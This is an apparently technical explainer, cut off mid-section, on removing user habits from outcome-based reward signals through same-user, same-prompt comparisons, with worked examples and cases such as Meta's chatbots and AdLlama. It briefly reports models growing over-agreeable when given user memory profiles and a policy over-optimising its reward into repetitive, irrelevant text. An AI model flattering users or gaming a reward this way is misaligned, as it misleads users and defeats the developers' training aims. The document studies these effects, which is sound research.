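# Comparing responses for the same user and prompt to remove user differences from outcome rewards

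## Why a user's habits can be mistaken for a good response

Developers can train a language model on what users do after it responds. A user may click a link, add a heart, continue the conversation, come back the next day, or keep the code the model wrote. Developers compute a training signal called an outcome reward from events like these. The older and better-known signal comes from paid annotators, who judge responses against guidelines. Outcome rewards cost less to gather and come from the people who use the product, but they depend on the user as well as the response. Some users give hearts freely and others almost never do, whatever the model writes. Training that ignores this difference can reward a response because it went to a user who gives hearts freely.

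Companies already train on outcomes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards and ships an updated version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Two of the measures are whether the model's edits persist in the user's codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a chatbot's message, which only about 0.1% of messages get. The paper also lists thumbs up or down, the mood of the next message and a return visit the following day as possible signals.

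### Reward models, policies and advantages

Real users cannot react to every response that a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for them. It scores a response in its context, which is everything fixed before the response: the user, the prompt, the conversation so far and any stored memory (notes about the user that some products keep from earlier chats and add to the model's input). The reward model may receive much less than this. Han and colleagues' reward model takes up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response, and estimates the probability that the response gets a heart. Other facts about the user can affect the score only through hints in that text.

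The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response in each context. Training changes those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes REINFORCE, an early algorithm whose components are still used in current ones. Each update is the product of a step size, the reward minus a baseline (called the advantage), and the direction of change that makes the response more probable. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a policy attempts one maths question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. With the average of 0.5 as the baseline, the right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, before any rescaling.

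### Devoted and casual users

The user offset is the part of an outcome that depends on the user and is the same whichever response the model gives. User-level confounding is a misleading link between features of responses and outcomes. It occurs only when users differ in their usual outcomes and also receive different mixes of responses. If generous and stingy users all get the same mix, differences in generosity add scatter to the data but don't favour any kind of response. There is also no confounding when all users have the same habits, even if they receive different responses.

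In an invented example, a chatbot has devoted users and casual users, who send it the same sorts of prompts. The policy's input includes a stored memory of each user, and the policy writes warmly to most of the devoted users and plainly to most of the casual ones.

| | Share of users | React with a heart | Get a warm response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted | 50% | 30% of the time | 80% of the time |
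| Casual | 50% | 5% of the time | 20% of the time |

In this example, warmth doesn't affect whether a user gives a heart. Devoted users give hearts to 30% of responses and casual users to 5%, whether the responses are warm or plain. But in the company's logs, warm responses earn hearts 25% of the time and plain ones 10%, because devoted users received four out of five warm responses but only one in five plain ones. A reward model fitted to those logs, without the stored memory as an input, is likely to score warmth highly.

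Warmth probably does lead users to give more hearts. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of Meta's chatbot, and the version trained most heavily on predicted hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Since the assignment was random, the users' habits cannot explain the gap. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, but this version also said goodbye more often, and people tend to give hearts at the end of a chat, so the tone may not explain the whole increase. The example assumes that warmth has no effect so that any credit it receives is an error whose size is easy to see.

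The best measurement of how much users' habits differ comes from film ratings. In *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, Koren and Bell estimated an offset for each user and each film in a set of more than 100 million Netflix ratings, on a scale of one to five stars. The standard deviation was 0.41 stars for the user offsets and 0.48 for the film offsets, so ratings varied almost as much with the user as with the film. The variation between users could be larger or smaller for hearts on chatbot messages.

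Stored information about a user can change what a model writes, but the effect varies by model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and had five models give personal advice with and without that material. A memory profile drawn from the chats raised their measure of over-agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. They used synthetic personas, and a conversation with the wrong persona also increased agreement, so tailoring to the individual does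 not explain the whole increase. Both results compare a profile with no profile, so they apply most directly to a product where only some users have memory switched on. They are weaker evidence about differences between two users who both have it.

The two conditions may also occur together. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers for emotional content over more than three million conversations. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Users who described ChatGPT as a friend also tended to get more pet names from it. The pet names may make people attached, or people who are already attached may draw them out. The researchers write that a purely observational study cannot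 draw direct connections between the model's behaviour and usage patterns. The same ambiguity applies to a reward model trained on this kind of record.

Differences between users can affect responses through the prompt as well as through stored memory. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and so get responses full of jargon, and who also like detailed responses more than other people do. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both which responses people see and how they judge them. But the experts differ from other users in which responses they prefer, not just in how generously they rate, and a difference in preference is harder to remove than a constant offset in ratings.

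### The outcome as a sum

The devoted and casual users fit a simple equation. Write *u* for the user, *x* for the prompt together with the conversation so far, *y* for the response and *R* for the outcome:

*R* = *a*(*u*) + *b*(*x*) + *q*(*x*, *y*) + *e*

outcome = user offset + prompt offset + response effect + noise

The user offset *a*(*u*) is the habit a user brings to every response. The prompt offset *b*(*x*) is the request's own effect on the outcome. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI, so a prompt in one of those areas may be more likely to earn a heart whatever the response. The response effect *q*(*x*, *y*) is what this response adds in reply to this prompt, and is the only term that training should reward. The noise *e* is everything else, and averages zero.

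In the example, a heart counts as 1 and no heart as 0. The user offset is 0.30 for devoted users and 0.05 for casual ones, and the prompt offset and response effect are both zero. A devoted user gives a heart 30% of the time, so the noise is +0.70 when they do and −0.30 when they don't. Only differences between offsets matter here, so a common average of 0.175 with offsets of +0.125 for devoted users and −0.125 for casual ones would work equally well.

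Recommender systems have long used sums of this kind. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the example of Joe, who rates films 0.3 stars below average. If the average film gets 3.7 stars and *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more, the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Their full model adds a term for how well a particular film suits a particular user. The four-term equation above has no such term. Because *q* depends on *x*, a response can suit one prompt better than another, but the equation assumes that a given response to a given prompt is worth the same to every user. It also assumes that the response does not affect whether or how the outcome is recorded. Either assumption can fail, which would weaken the defence below.

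### Comparing responses in the same context

The proposed defence, same-context comparison, is to judge an outcome by whether it was better than the outcome of another response to the same user and prompt. The user adds one offset to both outcomes and the prompt adds another, so both offsets cancel in the difference between the outcomes.

The trouble is getting the second outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar put the problem in the language of potential outcomes, a standard framework for reasoning about causes. Each person has an outcome in waiting for every response the model might have given, but the log contains only the outcome of the response that the person actually got. A devoted user who got a warm response never shows what a plain one would have earned. Somebody has to arrange the comparison or approximate it, and there are three places in the training process to do so:

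- in the data, by recording outcomes or judgments for two or more responses to the same user and prompt;
- in the loss that trains the reward model (the formula for the error that training reduces), by fitting the difference between two responses' scores and not each outcome separately;
- in the baseline for the policy update, by subtracting from each response's reward an average over several responses to the same context.

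These three act on different things, and they differ in whether they remove the effect of the user's habits. People often confuse them because "comparing responses to the same prompt" describes all three.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's pipeline for its social chat characters, which contains all three kinds of comparison. Annotators rank alternative responses to the same conversation, so the data contains comparisons. The main reward model then trains on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss is also a comparison. One version of this model is called "pointwise" because it scores each response on its own after training, but its loss still compares two responses. For the policy update, the team chose a variant of GRPO. Standard GRPO takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt.

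Separate models predict users' own behaviour, such as whether a user gave a recorded response a thumbs up or continued the conversation within ten minutes. Each model makes a yes-or-no prediction about one response at a time, and its loss doesn't compare responses. The system's comparisons apply to the annotators' judgments, so they don't remove user offsets from the thumbs-up and continued-conversation signals. Nie and colleagues ended up using two of these signals, and only to select training examples. They call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

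In their heart-based training, Han and colleagues compare responses only at the last stage. Their reward model learns from one response at a time, labelled by whether it received a heart. During the policy update, the system samples four responses to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. All four share a context, so nothing about the user can directly favour one over another. But if the reward model has already learned to score warmth more highly because devoted users tend to receive warm responses, the warmest of the four still has an advantage.

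Even a comparison in the data removes only the effects that both sides share. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) ranks answers by platform votes only within the same question, because raw vote counts also reflect the question's exposure and its topic's popularity. This removes the prompt offset but doesn't hold the voters fixed, so if one answer drew voters who upvote more readily, that difference still affects the ranking.

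## What absolute scoring absorbs and what a same-user comparison removes

Absolute outcome regression trains a reward model to predict each recorded outcome separately. On the invented chatbot's logs, this method overestimates how many hearts warmth produces, and we can calculate by how much from the numbers in the example.

Suppose the reward model can tell a warm response from a plain one but cannot tell who received it. Developers usually train such a model with squared error, or with log loss when the outcome is yes or no. Both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome among cases that look the same to the model, so it learns one average for warm responses and another for plain ones. Since devoted users received 80% of the warm responses and 20% of the plain ones, the averages are:

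warm: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

plain: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

The reward model scores warm responses 15 percentage points higher than plain ones, although rewriting every plain response warmly would not gain any hearts. This false gain is the product of the two differences that user-level confounding requires. Devoted users' share of the warm responses is 0.6 higher than their share of the plain ones, and their usual rate of giving hearts is 0.25 higher than casual users' rate. Collecting more logs doesn't help, because a bigger sample only brings the estimated heart rates closer to 0.25 for warm responses and 0.10 for plain ones.

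The structure of squared-error loss explains why logs are so prone to this. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the loss for a group of responses to one prompt into the error in the differences between responses and the error in their average level. In ordinary logs each context has only one response, so the first part is zero and the whole loss concerns the level. Everything the model learns about warmth then comes from comparing responses in different contexts, usually with different users.

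Differences between prompts can mislead in the same way. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in open conversation, however much they like it. Suppose, for example, that users like 80% of both kinds of response, but copy 50% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational replies they like. The logged copying rates would be 40% and 4%, and a reward model could learn to favour text in the style of a reference book.

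### When a learned offset does no harm

The same regression is harmless if the reward model sees everything about the user that influenced the response. Given the stored memory that the policy read, it can learn a separate average for each type of user:

| What the reward model sees | Score for warm | Score for plain | Apparent gain from warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted user | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
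| Casual user | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| User type hidden | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

This model has learned to recognise satisfied users, since it scores every response to a devoted user 25 points higher. All the candidate responses for one user share those 25 points, so they cancel when the model ranks the candidates. The harm comes when the user type is hidden and the model has to infer it from the response. The model then treats warmth as a clue to the user type and gives warm responses higher scores because of it.

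Partial information about the user removes only some of the false gain. Suppose the conversation contains a hint about the user's type that is right nine times out of ten. The false gain then falls from 15 points to 7. Some remains because, even among users whom the hint marks as devoted, 97% of those with warm responses really are devoted, compared with 69% of those with plain ones. A reward model that reads only a few turns of chat probably has similarly partial information about the user.

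Even complete information is not enough if each type of user only ever gets one type of response. If every devoted user received warmth and every casual user received plain text, the logs would contain no casual users' reactions to warm responses, and the model would have to extrapolate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a related case with a public dataset of preference judgments. Some judgments rated helpfulness and others harmlessness, and every reward model received a label identifying which. When each kind of judgment covered only its own kind of prompt, all three model designs scored just under 55% on the unfamiliar combinations, where guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the prompts. The groups in that experiment differed in their preferences and not just in generosity, but both cases require mixed data.

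### What Meta's user-signal models learned

Nie and colleagues describe Meta's use of absolute outcome regression in a deployed product, its social chat characters. The classifiers predicted thumbs up, thumbs down, love reactions, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation. Their only inputs were the character's instructions and the conversation so far, so they had no other information about the user.

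Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied a lot between types of request, such as romantic roleplay and image generation. A classifier could therefore predict well from the type of request while ignoring the quality of the response. The classifiers also relied too heavily on the mood of earlier turns. The team observed both problems but gives no figures for their size.

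Both shortcuts use the context, so on their own they don't affect ranking, because every candidate reply to the same romantic prompt gets the same bonus. They can still make rankings worse in two ways. First, responses tend to resemble the requests they answer, so if romantic roleplay gets more thumbs up, the classifier may reward an affectionate phrase as a sign of roleplay, even in a reply about train times. Second, a classifier that gets most of its accuracy from the context may have learned little about responses, in which case the differences between its scores for two candidates are mostly noise. The observations at Meta fit either explanation.

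Other faults concerned the responses directly. Users often saved their thumbs up for the final answer instead of giving it to an early clarifying question, so the classifiers favoured long answers over useful questions. Reactions also clustered at the end of chats, where flattery is common.

The team concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, partly because of a failed release. Version 12's reward-model win rate over its predecessor reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, and depth of engagement was 2.9% lower in the test with real users. This failure is evidence about optimising too hard against any imperfect reward model, and doesn't bear on user offsets. The team kept two of the models for selecting training examples, one predicting continued conversation and the other thumbs up. In a small study, their results had broadly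 matched those of the annotator-based preference model on which chatbot versions were better.

### A better result from public conversations

Absolute regression on user feedback can also produce a useful reward model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge users' satisfaction from their next messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This produced about 186,000 responses, labeled on a four-step scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They then trained reward models to predict the label of each response on its own. Their larger model scored 69.7% on the hard portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the factually better response despite distracting differences in style, while the best of eight conventional models scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, their model scored 86.0%, below the best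 conventional score of 95.1%.

If a link between users and writing style had badly distorted these labels, the score on the hard portion of RM-Bench should have been lower. The result is therefore some evidence that the distortion was mild in this dataset, at least for the kinds of style the benchmark covers. WildChat may also lack the stored user memories that shape responses in the chatbot example.

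Peng and colleagues also report that their model is much better than conventional ones at predicting, across different conversations, whether a user will receive a response well. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that recognised satisfied users from the conversation would also do well, even if it had learned nothing about responses. The way the researchers prepared their data may encourage a model to do this. When a neutral message came within two turns of positive feedback on a similar topic, they relabelled the neutral case as positive, so a user's good mood after one response could change the label of another. The relabelling enlarged the positive set by 29% and improved some benchmark scores. The researchers checked 20 of the relabelled cases and judged the change right in 90% of them.

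### Why the offset cancels in a difference

Same-context comparison avoids having to identify the user at all. Take two responses, *y*₁ and *y*₂, to the same user and prompt, write out both outcomes with the four-term equation, and subtract:

*R*₁ − *R*₂ = [*a*(*u*) + *b*(*x*) + *q*(*x*, *y*₁) + *e*₁] − [*a*(*u*) + *b*(*x*) + *q*(*x*, *y*₂) + *e*₂]

= *q*(*x*, *y*₁) − *q*(*x*, *y*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

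The user and prompt offsets cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The noise averages zero, which leaves the difference between the two response effects. In the example, the average difference between warm and plain responses is zero for both devoted and casual users, so it is zero in any mixture of the two, and the false 15-point difference disappears.

The subtraction makes the data noisier. If the two noise terms are independent and equally variable, their difference has twice the variance of either. With hearts, many pairs are also uninformative, because a pair shows a preference only when exactly one of the two responses gets a heart. This happens in 42% of pairs from devoted users (2 × 0.30 × 0.70) and 9.5% of pairs from casual users (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so only about two pairs in a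 thousand would show a preference. The devoted users' generosity no longer favours warmth, but they supply over 80% of the pairs that show a preference, so the reward model mostly learns what they like.

Developers can also put the subtraction into the loss. Most reward models trained on preferences use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If *r* is the reward model's score, *y*w the winning response and *y*l the losing one, then

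loss = −log σ(*r*(*u*, *x*, *y*w) − *r*(*u*, *x*, *y*l)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

With scores of 2 for the winner and 1 for the loser, the difference is 1, the winner's predicted chance of winning is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Adding 5 to both scores changes none of these numbers. More generally, adding any function *g*(*u*, *x*) of the user and prompt to both scores changes their difference by *g*(*u*, *x*) − *g*(*u*, *x*) = 0, so the loss stays the same. Training therefore does not teach the model a user's offset or correct one it already has. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make this argument for shifts that depend on the prompt, and show that a regression loss instead pulls the model's average score for each prompt towards the average rating for that prompt.

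The loss removes offsets only if both outcomes in a pair come from the same context. Suppose a team pairs a warm response that a devoted user hearted with a plain response to the same prompt that a casual user didn't heart. The formula is the same, but the users' offsets differ, so the subtraction leaves a gap of 0.25 in favour of warmth.

### Fixed effects and conditional logit

Economists worked out the same cancellation long before language models. Chamberlain (1984), in *Panel Data*, a survey of methods for data that follow the same people or firms over time, begins with the example of a farm whose output depends on labour, soil and rainfall. The farmer knows how good the soil is and hires more labour where it is better, but the economist has no measure of soil quality. Comparing farms then overstates the effect of labour, because part of the extra output comes from better soil. Chamberlain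 warns that data from a single season may contain no evidence of this error.

With two seasons of data, the economist can subtract one year's figures from the other's for each farm. Soil quality is the same in both years, so it cancels, and the economist can compare the change in output with the change in labour. Soil quality is a fixed effect, an unmeasured quantity that stays constant across observations of the same unit. It corresponds to the user offset, and labour corresponds to warmth. An economist who could measure soil quality would need only one season, just as a reward model given the full context can learn from single outcomes.

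Such corrections can be large. Chamberlain estimated how much more young American men earned when collective bargaining set their wages. Controlling for fixed differences between the men reduced the estimate by 40%, so much of the apparent benefit of a union job seems to have come from differences in who held such jobs.

Yes-or-no outcomes such as hearts need a different method. Chamberlain (1980), in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, explains that estimating a separate offset for every user along with the effect of warmth generally gives the wrong answer when each user has few observations, however many users there are. In the simplest case, with one warm and one plain response per user, the estimated effect on the log-odds approaches twice its true value as the number of users grows. The odds are the chance of a heart divided by the chance of none. If warmth doubled the odds,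 we would estimate that it quadrupled them.

Conditional logit avoids estimating the offsets. It keeps only the pairs in which exactly one response got a heart, and asks which one it was. Suppose the log-odds of a heart are *a* + *s*₁ for the first response and *a* + *s*₂ for the second, where *a* is the user's offset. Then

P(the first got it, given that exactly one did) = e^(*a* + *s*₁) / (e^(*a* + *s*₁) + e^(*a* + *s*₂)) = σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

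The factor e^*a* appears in every term and cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula. Training a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs where a user gave a heart to one response but not the other therefore fits a conditional logit, with a neural network supplying *s*. The method makes no assumption about how offsets vary between users or how closely they are linked to the responses users receive. Georg Rasch used the same reasoning for intelligence tests around 1960, where a person's ability cancels, leaving the relative difficulty of the questions.

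The method cannot measure the effect of anything that never varies within a unit. On the farms, it removes the effect of altitude along with that of soil. If a chatbot always writes warmly to a user, that user's data contain no information about the effect of warmth.

### What has to be true

A same-user comparison removes a user's habits only if they add the same amount to every response on the scale used for the comparison. Subtracting hearts directly assumes that habits add the same number of percentage points to the chance of a heart, while conditional logit assumes that they add the same amount to the log-odds. If warmth has a real effect, the two assumptions usually can't both hold. For example, if warmth doubled the odds of a heart, devoted users would go from 30% to 46% and casual users from 5% to 9.5%. The effect is the same in log-odds, but it is 16 points for devoted users and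 4.5 for casual users. Conditional logit would recover the doubling, but converting it into extra hearts would require knowing the users' usual rates. Changing the scale doesn't solve the problem if users differ in whether they like warmth at all.

The direction of the correction can depend on the statistical model. In Chamberlain's study of how young children affect married women's participation in paid work, controlling for fixed differences between the women weakened the estimated effect in a probit model but strengthened it in a conditional logit model. The two models differ in scale and in how they treat those fixed differences, and Chamberlain offers several possible explanations without choosing between them.

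Differences between prompts are less of a concern here than differences between users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a prompt rarely just adds a constant to the score, since a summary, for example, should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. The cancellation still works because the response effect *q*(*x*, *y*) already depends on the prompt, but the reward model must still take the prompt as input.

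Given the context, the choice of response must also be random, or at least unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. This is easier to achieve with language models than on farms, because a policy normally draws its response at random, with probabilities that depend on its input, and the company can record that input. The randomness is lost if the product switches between models for reasons nobody logs, or if the second response exists only because the user disliked the first and asked for another.

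Random choice doesn't separate features that always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained Bradley-Terry models on pairs whose winner depended on a known mixture of truthfulness and instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the models on pairs where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy was 64.5% when the training correlation was zero and 57.8% when it was 0.9. Every comparison was between responses to the same prompt, so an offset can't explain the drop. If a chatbot's warm responses also tend to say goodbye, as Meta's did, comparing them with plain ones for the same user won't show which feature led the user to give a heart.

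Finally, one response must not affect the other's outcome. If a user sees two responses side by side and gives a heart only to the better one, each response's chance of a heart depends on the other response. The comparison can still rank them, but it doesn't show how many hearts either would earn alone. Responses shown one after the other can cause a worse error. Suppose the policy writes plainly to each user at first and turns warm only after receiving a heart. Then whenever a warm response follows a plain one, the plain one has received a heart. Devoted users give hearts to 30% of the warm responses, so simple subtraction makes warmth appear to lower the share of responses that get hearts by 70 percentage points, even though the users have only returned to their usual rate. Chamberlain warns more generally that differencing fails when earlier outcomes influence later inputs.

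### The loss of absolute levels

The subtraction also discards information that some decisions need. A Bradley-Terry model can rank two responses to a prompt, but its training doesn't determine whether both are good or both are bad, or how a response to one prompt compares with a response to another.

Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to train on the prompts their chatbot handled worst. They first selected prompts whose responses had the lowest average preference score. But the preference model wasn't trained to make scores comparable between prompts, and longer conversations got systematically lower scores whatever their difficulty. Selecting on the average over-represented roleplay and romantic prompts fourfold. The team then switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change their variance, so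 this measure avoids the problem. However, it misses prompts on which every response is equally bad, because their variance is low too.

The overall level of a reward model's scores for a prompt can be useful even when the training loss doesn't determine it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward-model scores across all prompts. The sets selected using six published reward models had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for separately generated responses to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The drop was largest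 for a model trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss doesn't determine these levels. They were still informative, probably because a single network scores every prompt and what it learns from one carries over to others.

That information may be missing. In a later dataset, HelpSteer2, annotators' average ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores for the same six models.

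Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured the trade-off directly by training small reward models that differed only in whether their loss included each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model trained without the average, on differences alone, ordered 76.1% of pairs within a prompt correctly, against 75.3% for the model trained with it. But when each model selected responses across prompts, the set chosen by the model trained without the average had a rating 0.118 points lower.

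The averages in that experiment came from annotators who all rated responses on the same scale. With outcome rewards, the average for a context includes the user's offset, so restoring the averages also restores the effect of users' habits. The invented company, for example, might score its logs with a reward model that took the user's type as an input, then keep the half with the highest predicted hearts for further training. It would keep every response to a devoted user and discard every response to a casual one, even though the responses were equally good.

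## Collecting outcomes for two or more responses to the same request

Same-context comparison needs outcomes for at least two responses to the same request, but a user normally acts on only one. There are five common ways to obtain or approximate the missing outcome.

| Design | Same user? | Same prompt? | Outcomes it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses side by side | Yes | Yes | An immediate choice |
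| A regenerated answer | Yes | Yes | Rejecting one draft and accepting the next |
| Interleaved results | Yes | Yes | Clicks on separate items in a list |
| Alternating systems | Yes | Similar | Whatever happens before the next switch |
| One item in several versions | No | Yes | Whatever the company can trace to the version each person saw |

### Two answers for one user

A chatbot can show two answers side by side and ask which one the user prefers. This design holds more fixed than any other, because the user, the prompt and the moment are the same for both answers. But it measures only immediate preference. Because the user has read both answers, their return the next day can't be attributed to either one. Users also choose before trying the answers out, so they may prefer code that looks tidy but fails an hour later.

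Some users always pick the answer on the left. Placing the answers at random stops this habit from favouring either one, but the habit still pulls the measured win rate towards 50%. If 20% of users always pick the left and 70% of the others prefer answer A, then A wins only 66% of the time.

When a user regenerates an answer during ordinary use, the log contains two responses to the same user and prompt. Comparing first answers with second answers is misleading, because the user requested the second after the first disappointed them. Suppose every answer has a 60% chance of satisfying the user, and users regenerate only when dissatisfied. In the resulting pairs, none of the first answers and 60% of the second answers satisfied the user, even though every answer had the same chance of doing so.

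These pairs can still show which of two drafts is better if both come from the same model with the same settings, because either draft is then equally likely to come first. Suppose draft A satisfies a user 70% of the time and draft B 50%. When A comes first, the user rejects A and then accepts B 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). When B comes first, the user rejects B and then accepts A 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7). So A is the accepted draft in 70% of the pairs that end in acceptance, the same result conditional logit would give if we had independent outcomes for both drafts.

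This stops working if the product uses a different model for the second try, or shows the model its rejected draft. For example, if second tries are always longer, the longer answer wins every pair, whether or not users prefer longer answers. It also stops working if the first draft changes how the user judges the second. An explanation may seem clearer only because the user has just read another one.

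Search engines have long used a third design, interleaving, to compare two ranking methods. In one common version, the two methods take turns adding their highest-ranked remaining result to a single list, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. Suppose method A ranks pages 1, 2, 3, 4 and method B ranks pages 3, 5, 1, 6. If A goes first in the first round and B in the second, the combined list is page 1 from A, pages 3 and 5 from B, and page 2 from A. If the user clicks pages 3 and 5, B is credited with two clicks and A with none. The coin tosses give both methods the same chance at the top positions, which attract more clicks.

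Interleaving only works when a response can be split into independent items. It could work for a chatbot that recommends five films, but alternating sentences from two essays would produce nonsense. It also can't attribute what the user does after leaving the page to either method, because both contributed to what the user saw.

### Alternating systems and carry-over

A company can instead switch one user between two systems over a series of similar tasks. A code editor might use system A for a developer's first request and system B for the second, then record how much of each edit the developer keeps. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial. Subtracting the user's results under B from their results under A cancels the user offset. The prompt offsets don't cancel in any one pair because the requests differ, but they average out over many pairs if the company assigns the systems at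 random.

The main danger is carry-over, in which one response affects the outcome of the next. Suppose developers keep 64% of system A's edits and 60% of system B's when each works on code that neither has edited. A also leaves the code tidier, which adds 6 percentage points to the share of edits kept on the next request, whichever system handles it. Half the developers get A first and half get B first.

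| Order | Kept on first request | Kept on second request | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 64% | 66% | −2 points |
| B then A | 60% | 64% | +4 points |

The average difference is 1 point, although A's edits are really 4 points better. In general, if *c* is what each system adds to the next outcome, this design measures

(*q*A − *q*B) + (*c*B − *c*A) / 2

where *q* is the effect of each system's own response. Random order removes order effects such as fatigue, which lower the second outcome equally for both systems, but it doesn't remove a difference in carry-over. A break between tasks can help if the effect fades, as a bad mood does, but tidy code stays tidy.

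The company could get the right comparison, 64% against 60%, by using only the first requests. This compares different developers, but their habits only add noise because chance decided who got A first. Random assignment between users is therefore an alternative to comparing responses within one user, though it needs more data.

For delayed outcomes, the design depends on the length of the delay. The company can alternate systems on every request if it sees each result before the next request. To measure whether users return the following day, it could switch systems every week. Some outcomes, such as cancelling a subscription, happen at most once per user, so the company has to assign different systems to different users at random. Alternating on every request can still measure whether an edit survives for a month if the editor records which response produced each line and later responses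 don't rewrite those lines.

The last design shows several versions of one item to different people. It works however long the outcome takes to arrive, as long as each person sees only one version. It suits text with many readers, such as an ad, a product title or a notification. Comparing the versions removes the effect of everything about the item that they share, but it doesn't remove the effect of readers' habits, because each version has different readers. The comparison is therefore fair only if the audiences are alike.

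### AdLlama

Meta used this last design to train AdLlama, a model that suggests variations of an advertiser's text for ads on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that advertisers could already enter several texts of their own for one ad and let Meta's system test them. The researchers took English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had displayed at least 2,000 times each. They paired ads that were identical except for the body text. The winner of each pair was the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of displays that led to a click.

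This produced about 7 million pairs, which the researchers used to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The advertiser asks the model for text, but the outcomes come from the people who see the ad. Pairing removes the advertiser's offset, such as the effect of a popular brand, along with the effects of the picture and the product, but not the viewers' offsets.

The researchers also trained a "pointwise" model to predict each text's click-through rate separately. They found it was worse at ordering similar texts, but don't say by how much. Like the classifiers for Meta's chat characters, it may have learned more about the context, such as whether the business was a restaurant or an estate agent, than about the wording.

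The pairwise model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors must come from chance in the clicks. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 impressions. The better text would have the higher recorded rate only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge of wording would pick the recorded winner in only about 64% of such pairs. Pairs with more impressions or larger differences in click-through rate would be easier to predict.

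Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly. They subtracted a length penalty from the score because AdLlama tended to write too much. Scores kept rising even after the texts started becoming repetitive or irrelevant, so the team chose which version of AdLlama to keep using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human judgments.

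Over ten weeks in early 2024, the researchers tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers. They randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate sample rewrites written by people and by a larger language model. Advertisers given AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03).

The trial is good evidence that training on clicks helped advertisers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. AdLlama was trained with click data, a reward model and reinforcement learning, and the imitation model was trained with none of these. To isolate pairing, Meta would have needed a third group of advertisers using a model trained on the same clicks with the pointwise reward model. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, while the number of ads stayed about the same. This gave Facebook's delivery system more texts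 to choose from for each ad, which may have raised the click-through rate by itself.

### Who saw which text

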